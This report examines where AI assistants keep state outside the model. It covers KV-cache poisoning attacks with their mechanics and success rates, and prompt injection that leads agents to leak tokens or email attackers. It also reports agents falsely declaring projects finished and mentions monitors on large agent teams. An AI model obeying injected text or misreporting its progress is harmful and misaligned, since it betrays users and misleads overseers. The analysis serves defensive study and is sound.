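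The collapse at 50% may have a technical cause. Keys encode each token's position, and the published procedure copies them without adjustment, so the inserted entries carried positions from the start of the star answer. A swap that adjusted the positions might work more often. Ganesh and colleagues used only one pair of topics and one reply per conversation, and they did not compare the swap with inserting the same passage as text. Their results show that a model can follow an inserted past, but not how precisely an attacker could control the model. Fu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of precise effects, since moving only the recurrent state changed which of two private rules a model favoured.

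### Altering a cache through ordinary requests

Ordinary prefix caching reuses a passage's cache only if all the text before the passage is identical. Some newer systems, including the commercial product LMCache, can also reuse the cache when the passage appears after different text. This saves more computation, but because a passage's cache depends on the text before it, the reused entries differ from those the model would have computed in the new context.

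Zhang and colleagues exploited this difference. Their attacker submits a widely used passage, such as a company's FAQ, after a specially constructed prefix. The prefix alters the cache entries that the server stores for the FAQ. When another user sends a request containing the same FAQ, the server may load the altered entries, even though the attacker wrote nothing in that request. The attack needs no special access, but it works only if users share such a cache.

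When prefixes were optimised on a copy of the target model, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 94% of cases on average. Prefixes optimised on an 8-billion-weight Llama model produced the chosen answer in about 37% of cases on a 70-billion-weight one. The tests also assume that the attacker's version enters the cache and that the server reuses it. The danger is greatest for moderately popular documents, because a very popular passage may already have a harmless cache entry and a rare one may never be needed again. This attack does not work on ordinary prefix caching, because the same model computes the same state from the same preceding text, apart from rounding.

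*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports a related problem in systems that save caches of past reasoning to help with later questions. An attacker using only the chat interface leads the model to produce misleading reasoning and then a harmless-looking response. The system discards the reasoning but stores the response with its cache, which the model computed while the misleading reasoning was still in its context.

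To isolate the effect, Zhu and colleagues made two caches for the same response, one computed after the misleading reasoning and one computed from the response alone. All three models gave the attacker's answer more often with the first cache, on all three sets of tasks. When the researchers changed the answer supported by the discarded reasoning, the model's probabilities shifted towards the new answer, so the cache held specific information from the discarded text.

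The attack succeeded in up to 79% of cases when the later question was the one the attacker had prepared for, and in 16% to 46% when the system retrieved caches for related questions. A program that detects prompt injection flagged only 1% of the stored responses. That makes the attack seem harder to detect than it is, because the responses also contained the attacker's wrong answer, which a fact-checker might catch. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

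A text log that omits the discarded reasoning is thus an incomplete record of the state behind the next reply, and a cache rebuilt from the log will lack that reasoning's influence. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting all the text that contributed to a cache before storing it. Their result also suggests a way around the Hangman proof. If a server kept the cache of the host's last reply, the word GALAXY could in principle still influence the game after the provider had deleted the reasoning. Ordinary prefix caching avoids this too, because deleting the reasoning changes the text before the reply, so the server has to recompute the reply's cache entries.

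### Deleting a passage from a cache

The same dependence on earlier text makes it hard to remove something from a cache. If an operator discovers a malicious web page mid-session and deletes its entries, all the later entries still carry its influence. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested this with contexts that gave two values for the same key, erasing the earlier value and then asking the model for the remaining one. Deleting the earlier value's entries and closing the gap could fail completely, and telling the model to ignore the passage was also unreliable.

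The exact solution is to recompute everything after the deleted passage. The time this took grew 17.6-fold as the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Li and colleagues trained an adapter that writes replacement entries meant to cancel the passage's effect. The adapter's time grew by only 29.6% over the same range, and it matched full recomputation on the two-value test. When the passage was a malicious file that redirected an agent's choice of tools, full recomputation was more accurate than the adapter but took 10.7 times as long.

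The adapter doesn't change the later entries, so it suppresses the passage's effect on replies without removing every trace of it. That may be enough to make an agent usable again, but it is a poor way to fulfil a user's request to delete personal data. *Memory as a cache* (2026) designs the memory so that deleting a block leaves the memory exactly as if the model had never processed that block. Models recalled a planted fact in up to 82% of cases before deletion and in at most 0.3% afterwards, the same as when the fact was never planted.

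### Defences and their costs

The right defence depends on what access the attacker has.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering text from a cache | Read access to the cache and suitable weights | Encryption |
| Breaking KV-Cloak | Read access to protected caches and an ordinary account | Encryption, or new secrets for each request |
| Timing replies | An ordinary account | Separate caches for each user |
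| History Swapping | Write access to the cache | Encryption that detects changes |
| HijackKV | An ordinary account, if users share caches of passages | Separate caches, reuse of exact prefixes only |
| Poisoned reasoning caches | An ordinary account, if users share saved reasoning | Inspecting all the text, recomputing from what remains |

Yi and colleagues propose VeilKV, which encrypts each cache, ties it to its owner and request, and checks it for changes before the model can load it. In their tests, it rejected all 493,640 tampering attempts. For prompts of 32 to 767 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, protecting the cache took 103 to 555 milliseconds and recovering it took 37 to 494. Recomputing 767 tokens would take about 65 milliseconds at the prefill rate Ling and colleagues measured on a different chip. Storing the encrypted text and running prefill again could therefore be faster for short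 prompts. VeilKV is a prototype, so better software might change that comparison. The AES measurement in *Shadow in the Cache* also comes from a simple implementation.

A check that needs less computation can catch accidental damage. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes storing a hash of each block and checking it every time the server reuses the block. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. An attacker who can also replace the stored hash could evade this check, which is why VeilKV's check depends on a secret key. Neither check would stop HijackKV or the poisoned reasoning caches. In both attacks, the server itself computed the harmful entries, so they pass as genuine.

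Bugs can mix up users' caches without any attacker. *KVGuard* (2026) describes a request that was allowed only to read a shared block but wrote the vectors for the word "job" into it. KVGuard records which requests may read or write each block and checks every access against those permissions.

Recomputing part of a reused passage weakens HijackKV but does not eliminate it. With one method, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time after a fifth of the passage was recomputed. Recomputing four-fifths reduced this to 11.5% but took 3.5 times as much computation. Discarding the cache and running prefill on the full text removes the altered entries but repeats the computation that caching was meant to save. It would not remove a poisoned note, because the note is part of the text.

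## How deployed agent services keep state outside the model

An agent may work on one task for hours, and any machine involved can fail in that time. Because the model keeps nothing, the work so far survives only if the company running the agent has stored it where another instance can reach it.

### Log, harness and sandbox

Anthropic runs agents for customers through a service called Managed Agents. *Scaling Managed Agents*, which the company published in April 2026, describes a first version that put everything for a session into one container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The container held the session log, the harness and the *sandbox*, where Claude runs code and edits files. This design was simple to build, but if the container failed, the session was lost.

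Containers that stopped responding were almost as bad. Engineers outside the container could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find the cause, they had to open a command line inside the container, but it often held the customer's data too, so in practice they couldn't debug it. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

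The new version separates the session log, the harness and the sandbox. The session log is kept in durable storage, and the harness holds nothing that has to survive a crash. The harness treats the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and getting back a string. Any of the three can fail or be replaced without causing the others to fail, and one instance can pass its sandbox to another.

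Suppose an agent is repairing the lunch-ordering website of Maya's daughter's school when its harness crashes:

1. Claude asks to run the website's tests. The harness records the request in the log as event 41 and sends it to the sandbox.
2. The sandbox reports that two tests failed. The harness records this as event 42 and then crashes.
3. The service starts a new harness with the command `wake(sessionId)`.
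4. The new harness calls `getSession(id)` and receives events 1 to 42.
5. It builds a context from them and calls Claude, which continues with the two failed tests.

Recovery is harder if the crash comes after the sandbox has acted but before the harness has recorded the result. The log ends at event 41, and the new harness has no record of whether the tests ran. It can safely run them again, but resending an email to 300 parents would do harm. The usual remedy is to give each action a unique number so that the receiving service can ignore a repeat.

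If the sandbox dies instead, the harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude can ask for a new sandbox. The log records that Claude edited a file, but the file was in the old sandbox. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the service saves a copy of the container when a session goes idle. Edits made since the last copy could still be lost unless Claude had sent them to a code repository.

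A request can also be lost before it reaches the log. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time and wake when, for example, a timer runs out or another program sends a message. If each source calls the agent directly, two messages arriving together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose a message. The guide therefore recommends an inbox, usually a database table, that stores each message until a separate program picks it up.

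### Credentials and waiting times

In the single container, code written by Claude ran next to the access tokens for the customer's other services. An attacker who got text into the context only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic could have issued tokens with narrower permissions, but it would have had to guess what an increasingly capable model could not do with them.

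The new version keeps most tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls an outside service, a proxy fetches the token from the vault and makes the call, so neither Claude nor the harness handles the token. For Git, a program that records every version of a project's files, the service uses the token to set up the repository when it creates the sandbox, so Claude can send and fetch changes without handling the token.

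This makes tokens harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. An agent that follows an attacker's instruction can still send harmful code through Git or an email through the proxy. The agents in Leong's experiments emailed the attacker with their ordinary email tool, which required no stolen token.

The separation also shortened the wait before a reply. Every session used to wait for its container to start and copy the code repository, even if the agent never ran any code. Now Claude can begin as soon as the service has fetched the pending events from the log. Anthropic reports that the time to first token fell by roughly 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile.

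Anthropic reported these figures for its own system without giving times in seconds or the number of sessions. A 90% drop could mean going from 20 seconds to 2 or from 2 seconds to 0.2. The figures compare the new design with Anthropic's earlier one, in which every session had to wait for a container to start. A competitor that kept spare containers running would have gained less from the change. Still, the explanation fits the figures, since slow container starts would have affected the longest waits most.

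### Why the log is not the context

A session can be many times longer than the context window, so the harness has to select what Claude receives in each call. It can compact earlier messages or trim items such as old tool results and past reasoning. If the agent keeps only the shortened version, the removed information is lost, like the overwritten budget in *MIGRO*'s example.

In Managed Agents, compaction changes the context but not the log. The harness can fetch any stretch of the log by position, such as the few events before a particular action, and rearrange the events before passing them to Claude. Two harnesses can therefore build different contexts from the same log. Anthropic kept context-building separate from the log because it can't predict how future models will need their contexts arranged.

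Suppose the school said at event 12 that no page may show a child's name, and compaction later dropped that instruction. It is still in the log when Claude adds an allergy list at event 350, but something has to prompt Claude or the harness to look for it, and the summary may contain no hint that it exists.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether it helps agents to have access to material removed from the context window. The study kept the basic loop of a coding harness fixed and varied its planning, tools and context management, comparing 176 matched settings across four models and two benchmarks. Making removed material recoverable didn't improve accuracy, and the models rarely fetched any. Context management helped mainly by preventing runs from failing when the window overflowed. The most efficient method removed material by simple rules first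 and had a model summarise only afterwards.

Coding may be an unusually easy case, because much of the state of the work is in the code, so an agent can reopen a file instead of searching the log. An instruction that the school gave only in conversation has no copy outside the log. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about investigating a session after something has gone wrong, which requires the full log even if the model never needed it.

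An agent can also use the log to correct its own notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called dreaming, which organises stored notes and corrects mistakes in them. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives an example from the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had recorded a building's position wrongly and kept returning to the same trap because of the note. During dreaming, it compared its notes with the original session logs, found the error and rewrote the note, and then got past that part of the game. This is a single case, but it agrees with Goyal and Ray's finding that a model could repair bad notes only when it had the original history.

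The same report describes how different models kept notes in the game. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one badge, while the much newer Fable 5 kept nine files and won four. Fable 5 is also better at most other things, so the comparison can't show how much the shorter notes helped.

### State that the client carries

Customers who don't want OpenAI to store their conversations can instead keep all the state in their own program, the client, which sends it with each request. OpenAI encrypts parts of this state.

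OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) demonstrates this with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The client sends the question and a description of a weather tool. It also sets one option that tells OpenAI not to store the exchange and another that asks for encrypted reasoning.
2. The model reasons and asks for the weather at the coordinates of Paris. OpenAI returns this tool request as readable text, along with the reasoning in encrypted form.
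3. The client looks up the weather. (The example simply supplies a temperature of 20 °C.)
4. The client sends back the question, the encrypted reasoning, the tool request and the temperature.
5. OpenAI's server decrypts the reasoning in its working memory, and the model uses it to continue.
6. The model replies that it is about 20 °C in Paris. The server encrypts any new reasoning, returns it to the client and discards its own copy.

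The model in step 5 can continue its earlier line of thought, although OpenAI has kept no record of it. In OpenAI's tests, sending the reasoning back raised results on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, by about 3%. The guide doesn't give the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how much of that gain was chance. According to the guide, the models of the time used old reasoning only within a turn, such as between a tool request and its result. Once the user sent a new message, the server ignored reasoning from earlier turns even if the client included it.

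OpenAI automatically turns storage off for organisations with a zero-data-retention contract. It states that it never writes the decrypted reasoning to disk, but clients cannot check this. The client has to store the conversation, so it becomes responsible for protecting and deleting it. If the client loses its copy, OpenAI has no copy to restore.

OpenAI handles compaction in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the client sends a long conversation and gets back all the user's messages, followed by one encrypted item that replaces the rest. In the example, a user asks for a web page for a dog-petting café. The request comes back word for word, and the page the model wrote is inside the encrypted item.

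This kind of compaction keeps the user's messages unchanged, which protects against one common loss. The instruction about the production database in Du's illustration would survive if the user had given it in a message. Tool results and the model's own findings aren't protected this way, and the client can't open the item to check which of them remain.

Encryption also limits inspection. If an attacker's claim entered an encrypted summary, the user could not find or remove it. The client's only remedy would be to discard the item and restart from a full transcript, if it had kept one. That transcript would also be the only thing useful to take to another company, whose model could use the messages, tool requests and results but not the encrypted items.

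### Failures when a client sends state back

*store: false breaks multi-turn computer-use*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows how a request can fail when an item refers to state the server has not stored. A developer was using GPT-5.4 to operate a task board in a browser, with storage turned off. The first response included a reasoning item with an identifier but no encrypted content. When the developer sent everything back unchanged, the server tried to look up the identifier and returned a "not found" error. Removing the reasoning item caused an internal server error instead.

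Another participant later reproduced the first error but not the second. Two workarounds succeeded in repeated tests, either asking for encrypted reasoning in the first request or leaving the reasoning item out of the second request. A third participant wrote that the identifier must be present even with encrypted content, although an invented one works too. If so, the server requires the field but gets the state from the encrypted content.

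These errors stop the program, so the developer notices them. OpenAI warns of a failure in its newer models that is harder to notice. If a client sends back a compacted conversation that it created with custom instructions, the server may drop the reasoning items that come after it. OpenAI has deprecated those instructions, but a client that still uses them might get a normal-looking reply even though the model has lost part of its earlier reasoning.

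### Software projects in shifts

A large software project can span many context windows. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a project "staffed by engineers working in shifts", each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions, using compaction to carry the work forward.

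Claude failed in two ways. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next instance had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the website to work again. Later in the project, an instance would see that many features existed and declare the whole job finished.

Anthropic's solution gives the first instance a special prompt to prepare the project for later instances rather than start building the website. This instance writes a script that starts the website, a progress file, and a list of more than 200 features, each marked as failing. It also saves the first version of the code in Git. Every later instance works on the features step by step, then leaves the code in working order and updates the progress file.

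The list addresses false claims that the job is finished, since an instance that finds 140 features still marked as failing has written evidence that it isn't. The instructions to work in small steps and leave clean code address the problem of half-built features. Together, the files record the goal and how far the previous instance got, both of which the memory tests in Goyal and Ray's experiment left out.

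The list is in JSON, a strict data format. According to a summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer, the team chose JSON because models were less likely to overwrite it than Markdown, a looser text format. An instance can still mark a broken feature as passing, so the method depends on honest testing.

Some of these precautions became unnecessary within months. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early when it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the context and started a new instance with a written handoff, which used extra tokens and time. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, so the author dropped the resets and ran each project as one long session with compaction.

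The 2026 harness also had one agent that wrote a detailed plan and another that tested the result, and all three agents exchanged written files. It shows that the resets could be removed once this other support was in place, not that compaction alone had become sufficient. It therefore need not conflict with the 2025 account, in which compaction was not enough for Opus 4.5.

### Many instances, one store

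Instances working at the same time can also share a store. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini (2026) had 16 instances write a compiler. Each instance worked on its own copy of the code and sent its changes to a shared Git repository. To claim a task, an instance added a text file with the task's name. If two instances tried to claim the same task, Git accepted only one file, and the other instance had to choose another task.

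Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the instances wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build Linux, although it relied on an existing compiler, GCC, for one step on ordinary PC chips. Every session began with an empty context, so Carlini told the instances to keep detailed progress files. When stuck on a bug, they often kept lists of failed approaches too.

The project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Some of the input was material that new instances read to catch up on the project, but an agent also resends its history with every call, so the ratio doesn't show how much input starting afresh required.

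The shared store worked while the instances had hundreds of separate tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Claiming tasks couldn't help because compiling Linux was a single task. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile a random selection of the files. Each instance used its own compiler on the remaining files, which differed for each instance, and so found different bugs.

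Anthropic has since tried a much larger team. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One agent led and gave work to the other 999. When just 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had to be stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore got its own sandbox, which had no internet access.

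The agents shared a Git repository and a Postgres database. The repository held the proofs and plans, and a program checked each proof that an agent submitted to the main version. The database held instructions, tasks and notes, and the agents used it to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. It handles simultaneous writes through *transactions*, which either take effect completely or not at all. If two agents try to claim statement 17 at the same moment, the database can record one claim and reject the other.

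One false or malicious note in a shared store can reach every agent that consults it. In this experiment, a classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Martin and colleagues compare this with the first complete proof in Lean, which Anthropic had published two months earlier. The token and line figures in the last column follow from their statement that the new run used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

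| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | an internal model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | an early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for such proofs | Git and a general database |
| Direction from a researcher | yes | none during the run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
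| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

Almost everything changed between the two runs, so the comparison can't show what the database contributed. The second team also started with 47 results already proved in the first run and a list of 60 statements to prove on the way. It might have been faster mainly because it had a better model, a better plan or more agents.

Some form of store was still important. In the September project, Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what had been done, and moving to Prove2Me solved the problem. Prove2Me records how each statement depends on smaller ones, so an agent can look up which statements are ready to prove. The November run shows that a team can manage without this specialised record, at least with a newer model and a prepared list.

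Proofs also suit this way of working because each statement is a clear task and a computer can check the result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A database alone wouldn't settle a disagreement between such peers.

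### Company accounts and controlled comparisons

A company's account of its own system can show that a design worked at least once. If 1,000 instances with separate contexts produce a proof that Lean accepts, they must have coordinated well enough to produce it, and Lean's check doesn't depend on Anthropic's opinion. These accounts are also good evidence of failures, which companies have little reason to invent. They are much weaker evidence of how often a design works and which part of it is responsible for its success, because the company chooses which runs to describe and usually changes several things at once.

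The 2026 account of long-running applications illustrates the difficulty. Its author asked a single agent and the full team of three to build the same program for making retro video games. Only the team's game responded to the controls, but the team cost over 20 times as much. A single agent with 20 times the budget and repeated attempts might also have produced a working game. When the author later removed many parts of the harness at once, performance fell, but it was unclear which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time was more informative, although a new model, Opus 4.6, arrived partway through.

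Independent comparisons of harnesses are rare. In *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 code repositories and 57 publications and described one test as almost the only proper measurement anyone had made. In that test, one model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses, and its success rate ranged from 68% to 88%.

That range is 17 to 22 tasks out of 25. If all eight harnesses were equally good and had an 80% chance on every task, the best and worst would typically differ by five or six tasks through luck alone. The real effect of luck would be smaller, because some tasks are easy or hard in every harness, but 25 tasks are too few to rank them. Wang's 176 matched settings are better evidence on context management for coding, but they don't test recovery from a crash. To measure that, a company could publish the share of interrupted sessions that finish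 correctly, compared with the share for uninterrupted sessions.

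## Moving users' memories, and services built to keep none

Most people who use an assistant have no harness or database of their own. The company stores their memory, so they have to export it when they change assistants. Other people would rather the company kept nothing. Moving memory and keeping none are possible only because the memory is separate from the model.

### Bringing a memory to Claude or Gemini

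Suppose Maya wants to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the steps:

1. Maya copies a prompt that Anthropic has written and pastes it into ChatGPT. It asks for every stored memory and anything else ChatGPT has learned about her, with dates where available and in her own words where possible.
2. ChatGPT replies with a list in plain text.
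3. Maya pastes the list into Claude's memory settings.
4. Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries, which she can review.

Details can be lost when ChatGPT writes the list and again when Claude turns it into entries. The prompt ends with a question about whether the list is complete, but ChatGPT can answer only from what its harness has put in the context, so a "yes" is weak evidence. Anthropic calls imports experimental. It designed Claude's memory mainly for work and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. The egg allergy is one such detail, so Maya would have to look for it among the entries and add it herself if it was missing.

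Moving memories out of Claude is simpler because the settings show the stored text as Claude receives it. Maya can copy that text without relying on a model's description of its memory.

Gemini also accepts a pasted list, and it can import whole conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user downloads an export file from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it as a .zip of up to 5 GB. The import can take a day. Maya could then continue the cake conversation in Gemini. If the short list left out the allergy, the original conversation would still contain it.

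However, Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training its models, so Maya's conversations with another company's assistant could become training data for Google. She can delete a single imported chat or a whole import.

Only adults with personal accounts can use the tool. In April 2026 it was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but Google has since announced it for British users in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

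Neither tool transfers internal state or encrypted reasoning, which another company's model couldn't use anyway. But a planted note transfers as easily as a true one. If ChatGPT's list includes the false claim about Maya's favourite shop, she copies that claim into Claude herself when she pastes the list.

### What portability law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to move their data since 2018. Article 20 applies to personal data that a person has provided to a company, if the company processes it automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract. On request, the company must supply the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and send it directly to another company where that is technically feasible. The receiving company doesn't have to accept the data.

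This rule is hard to apply to an assistant's memory, which mixes what users said with what a model concluded. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data that a company observes, such as a search history, but not data that it infers. Article 20 therefore covers Maya's message about the allergy, but it would not cover a note that she worries about feeding other people's children, which would be an inference. The stored note "daughter is allergic to eggs" is harder to classify because Maya provided the fact but a model chose the wording.

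Other rights do cover inferences. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, including conclusions a company has drawn about them. The company doesn't have to provide the copy in a form that another service can load. In California, inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone count as personal information. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose them on request, with an exception for trade secrets.

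In practice, the import prompts may retrieve more from a competitor's assistant than an Article 20 request would. Anthropic's prompt covers anything the assistant has learned about the user, so a model that complies will list its inferences too. But a company could train its model to decline such prompts while still providing the formal export that the law requires.

The GDPR does not prescribe a file format. It encourages companies to develop compatible formats but does not require them to run compatible systems. Android Authority notes that Gemini's tool has no direct connection to other assistants, so users have to transfer the data by hand. Two of the largest companies rely on copy and paste, which suggests that no common format for memories has been widely adopted.

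A shared format could record details that a plain-text list leaves out. In its prompt, Anthropic asks for the date and content of each memory, but not whether the user stated it or the model inferred it, or whether a newer fact has replaced it. The new assistant needs the source of an entry to judge how far to trust it, and needs to know whether it has been replaced to avoid acting on outdated information.

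One argument for letting users take their memories with them is that users did much of the work of creating those memories. Anthropic uses this argument to win customers from its competitors in its advertisement *Switch to Claude without starting over* ("You've spent months teaching another AI how you work"), but it applies equally to people leaving Claude. Letting users move their memories also helps competition. Android Authority points out that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their history, which protects whichever company got them first.

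There are also reasons for limits. Anthropic says that a memory focused on work makes Claude a better collaborator. A company can argue that its inferences are its own product. Other people's privacy seems a better reason, because Maya's chats also describe her daughter, who never agreed to a transfer. Under Article 20, moving data must not harm the rights of others. This matters most for whole transcripts, since someone can review a one-page list before pasting it but is unlikely to reread three years of chats.

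### What the service keeps when the model keeps nothing

After the switch, ChatGPT's servers still have Maya's conversations unless she deletes them. The model is stateless, but the service around it may keep the transcript, memory notes, server logs, KV caches and backups. Deleting a conversation from the visible list doesn't necessarily remove every copy at once.

A well-known fault in March 2023 came from this surrounding software. Some ChatGPT users could see titles from another user's chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the cause to a bug in an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache of user information. The servers used a shared pool of connections to the cache. With Oskar and Maya as the two users, the fault worked like this:

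1. A server asks the cache for Oskar's data over one of the connections.
2. The server cancels the request before it has read the answer.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with Oskar's data still waiting in it.
4. The server uses the same connection for a request from Maya, reads the waiting data and treats it as hers.

Usually the data was of the wrong type and caused an error. But if the server expected a list of titles and received one, the answer looked valid. A change that OpenAI made early on 20 March caused many more cancellations, which led to more mix-ups.

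Users may also have been able to see the first message of someone else's new conversation. Payment details, such as an address and the last four digits of a card, may have been visible to someone else for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI believes that very few people's details were revealed. It fixed the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The fault did not involve the language model, so changing how much the model remembers would have made no difference.

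The most similar later case is from Character.AI, a chatbot company. Tangermann reports in *Controversial Chatbot Company Character.AI Appears to Have Accidentally Let Users See Each* that many users were signed into strangers' accounts, with access to entire chat histories.

In other cases from 2026, outsiders could reach stored conversations:

- In January, one person accessed over 300 million chats from the app Chat & Ask AI, according to Make Tech Easier's *Think Your AI Chats Are Private?*.
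- In July, Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reported that Claude conversations had turned up in Google's search results.
- In October, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) described an exposed storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody has confirmed that anyone misused them.
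- Also in October, OpenAI fixed a flaw through which a malicious shared link could steal a user's private chats. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports that the researchers who found it tested it only on their own accounts.

A court can also make a company keep data longer than it intended. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times' copyright case. The court lifted the order later that year. An order like this can't recover conversations a company never stored.

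### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A company can promise not to log conversations, but users normally can't check whether it does. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives examples of how a company can break this promise unintentionally. A software update may add a log that happens to include user data, or an engineer fixing an outage may copy data from a live server.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. If Maya's phone needs help from a larger model, the process is roughly as follows:

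1. The phone assembles a request containing the prompt, the choice of model and its settings. Anything personal that the model needs has to be in there, since the servers have no record of her.
2. The phone contacts Apple through a relay run by another company, which hides its internet address. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying Maya. Apple's system suggests a few available servers.
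3. The phone checks each server's *attestation*, a signed statement of exactly which software the server is running. It accepts only software that Apple has entered in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
5. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the response and deletes the data.

Each server encrypts its disk with a random key that it creates at startup and never saves, so if the deletion in step 5 misses something on the disk, a full restart makes it unreadable. The servers also have no remote login for engineers and no general-purpose logging. Only predefined kinds of log entries can leave the machine.

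According to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review, the claim that nothing remains can be true if the servers only run models. If Apple trained models on the requests, some of the data would remain in the weights. Apple's description mentions only running models.

The public log lets outsiders check the servers' software. Apple publishes a fingerprint of all that software in the log, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. Apple also releases the software within 90 days, along with a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac. If Apple added a line of code that saved prompts, it would have to list the altered software in the log, or phones would not use it. Researchers could then find the line, though perhaps only weeks later.

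One researcher used the simulated server to find a serious gap. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* explains that a startup program unpacked archives without checking where their files would end up, so a malicious archive could place a settings file on the server's disk. The file switched on a logging program and sent its output to the attacker, including which app had sent a request, how many tokens the request contained and how long the model took.

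The attestation didn't distinguish a modified server from a clean one, because it covered the installed software, all of which was genuine, but not the settings file that changed the software's behaviour. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) adds that the attacker would have needed a privileged position in the network. Apple fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $150,000.

The researcher ran the tests only on the simulated server, and the values reported were information about requests, not their text. The case shows that the guarantee had a hole and that the outside checking can work, since someone with no access to Apple's data centres found the hole.

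### Google's and Meta's versions

Google and Meta have built similar services. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on its phones, and Meta's Private Processing handles tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages. The table compares the three services, using the description of Google's from its launch in November 2025.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data lasts until | the response is sent | the session ends | the session ends |
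| What outside researchers can inspect | all server software | fingerprints of the server software | server software, if Meta accepts them as eligible |
| What they cannot inspect | some of the source code | the servers' attestations | the models and system prompts |

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that a user's data is inaccessible to everyone else, "including Google". *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit by NCC Group, a security company that Google hired, concludes that the design protects well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose user data if it decided to.

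This is because an internal Google system determines which servers are genuine. If Google made that system approve an altered server that copied the data, the user's phone would accept it. Anderson and colleagues think some power of this kind is unavoidable. A chip has to process the request in readable form, so whoever designs the chip could add a way to extract it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a language model.

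The same reasoning applies to Apple when it uses its own chips. The public log makes it hard for Apple to change the software unnoticed, but the log can't show what is inside the hardware. A newer version reduces the dependence on a single manufacturer. In 2026 Apple began to run some requests in Google's data centres, on Nvidia and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, at least two independent manufacturers must vouch for the software on any component that could be abused to leak data.

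Using more suppliers also means using more products that can have flaws. CRN's *Intel* reports that Google's researchers found a serious flaw in TDX, the Intel technology that isolates one program's data from the rest of the machine. The flaw was in the feature that moves a running virtual machine to another server, and it would have let an untrusted operator defeat the protection completely. Apple says it doesn't rely on such technology alone.

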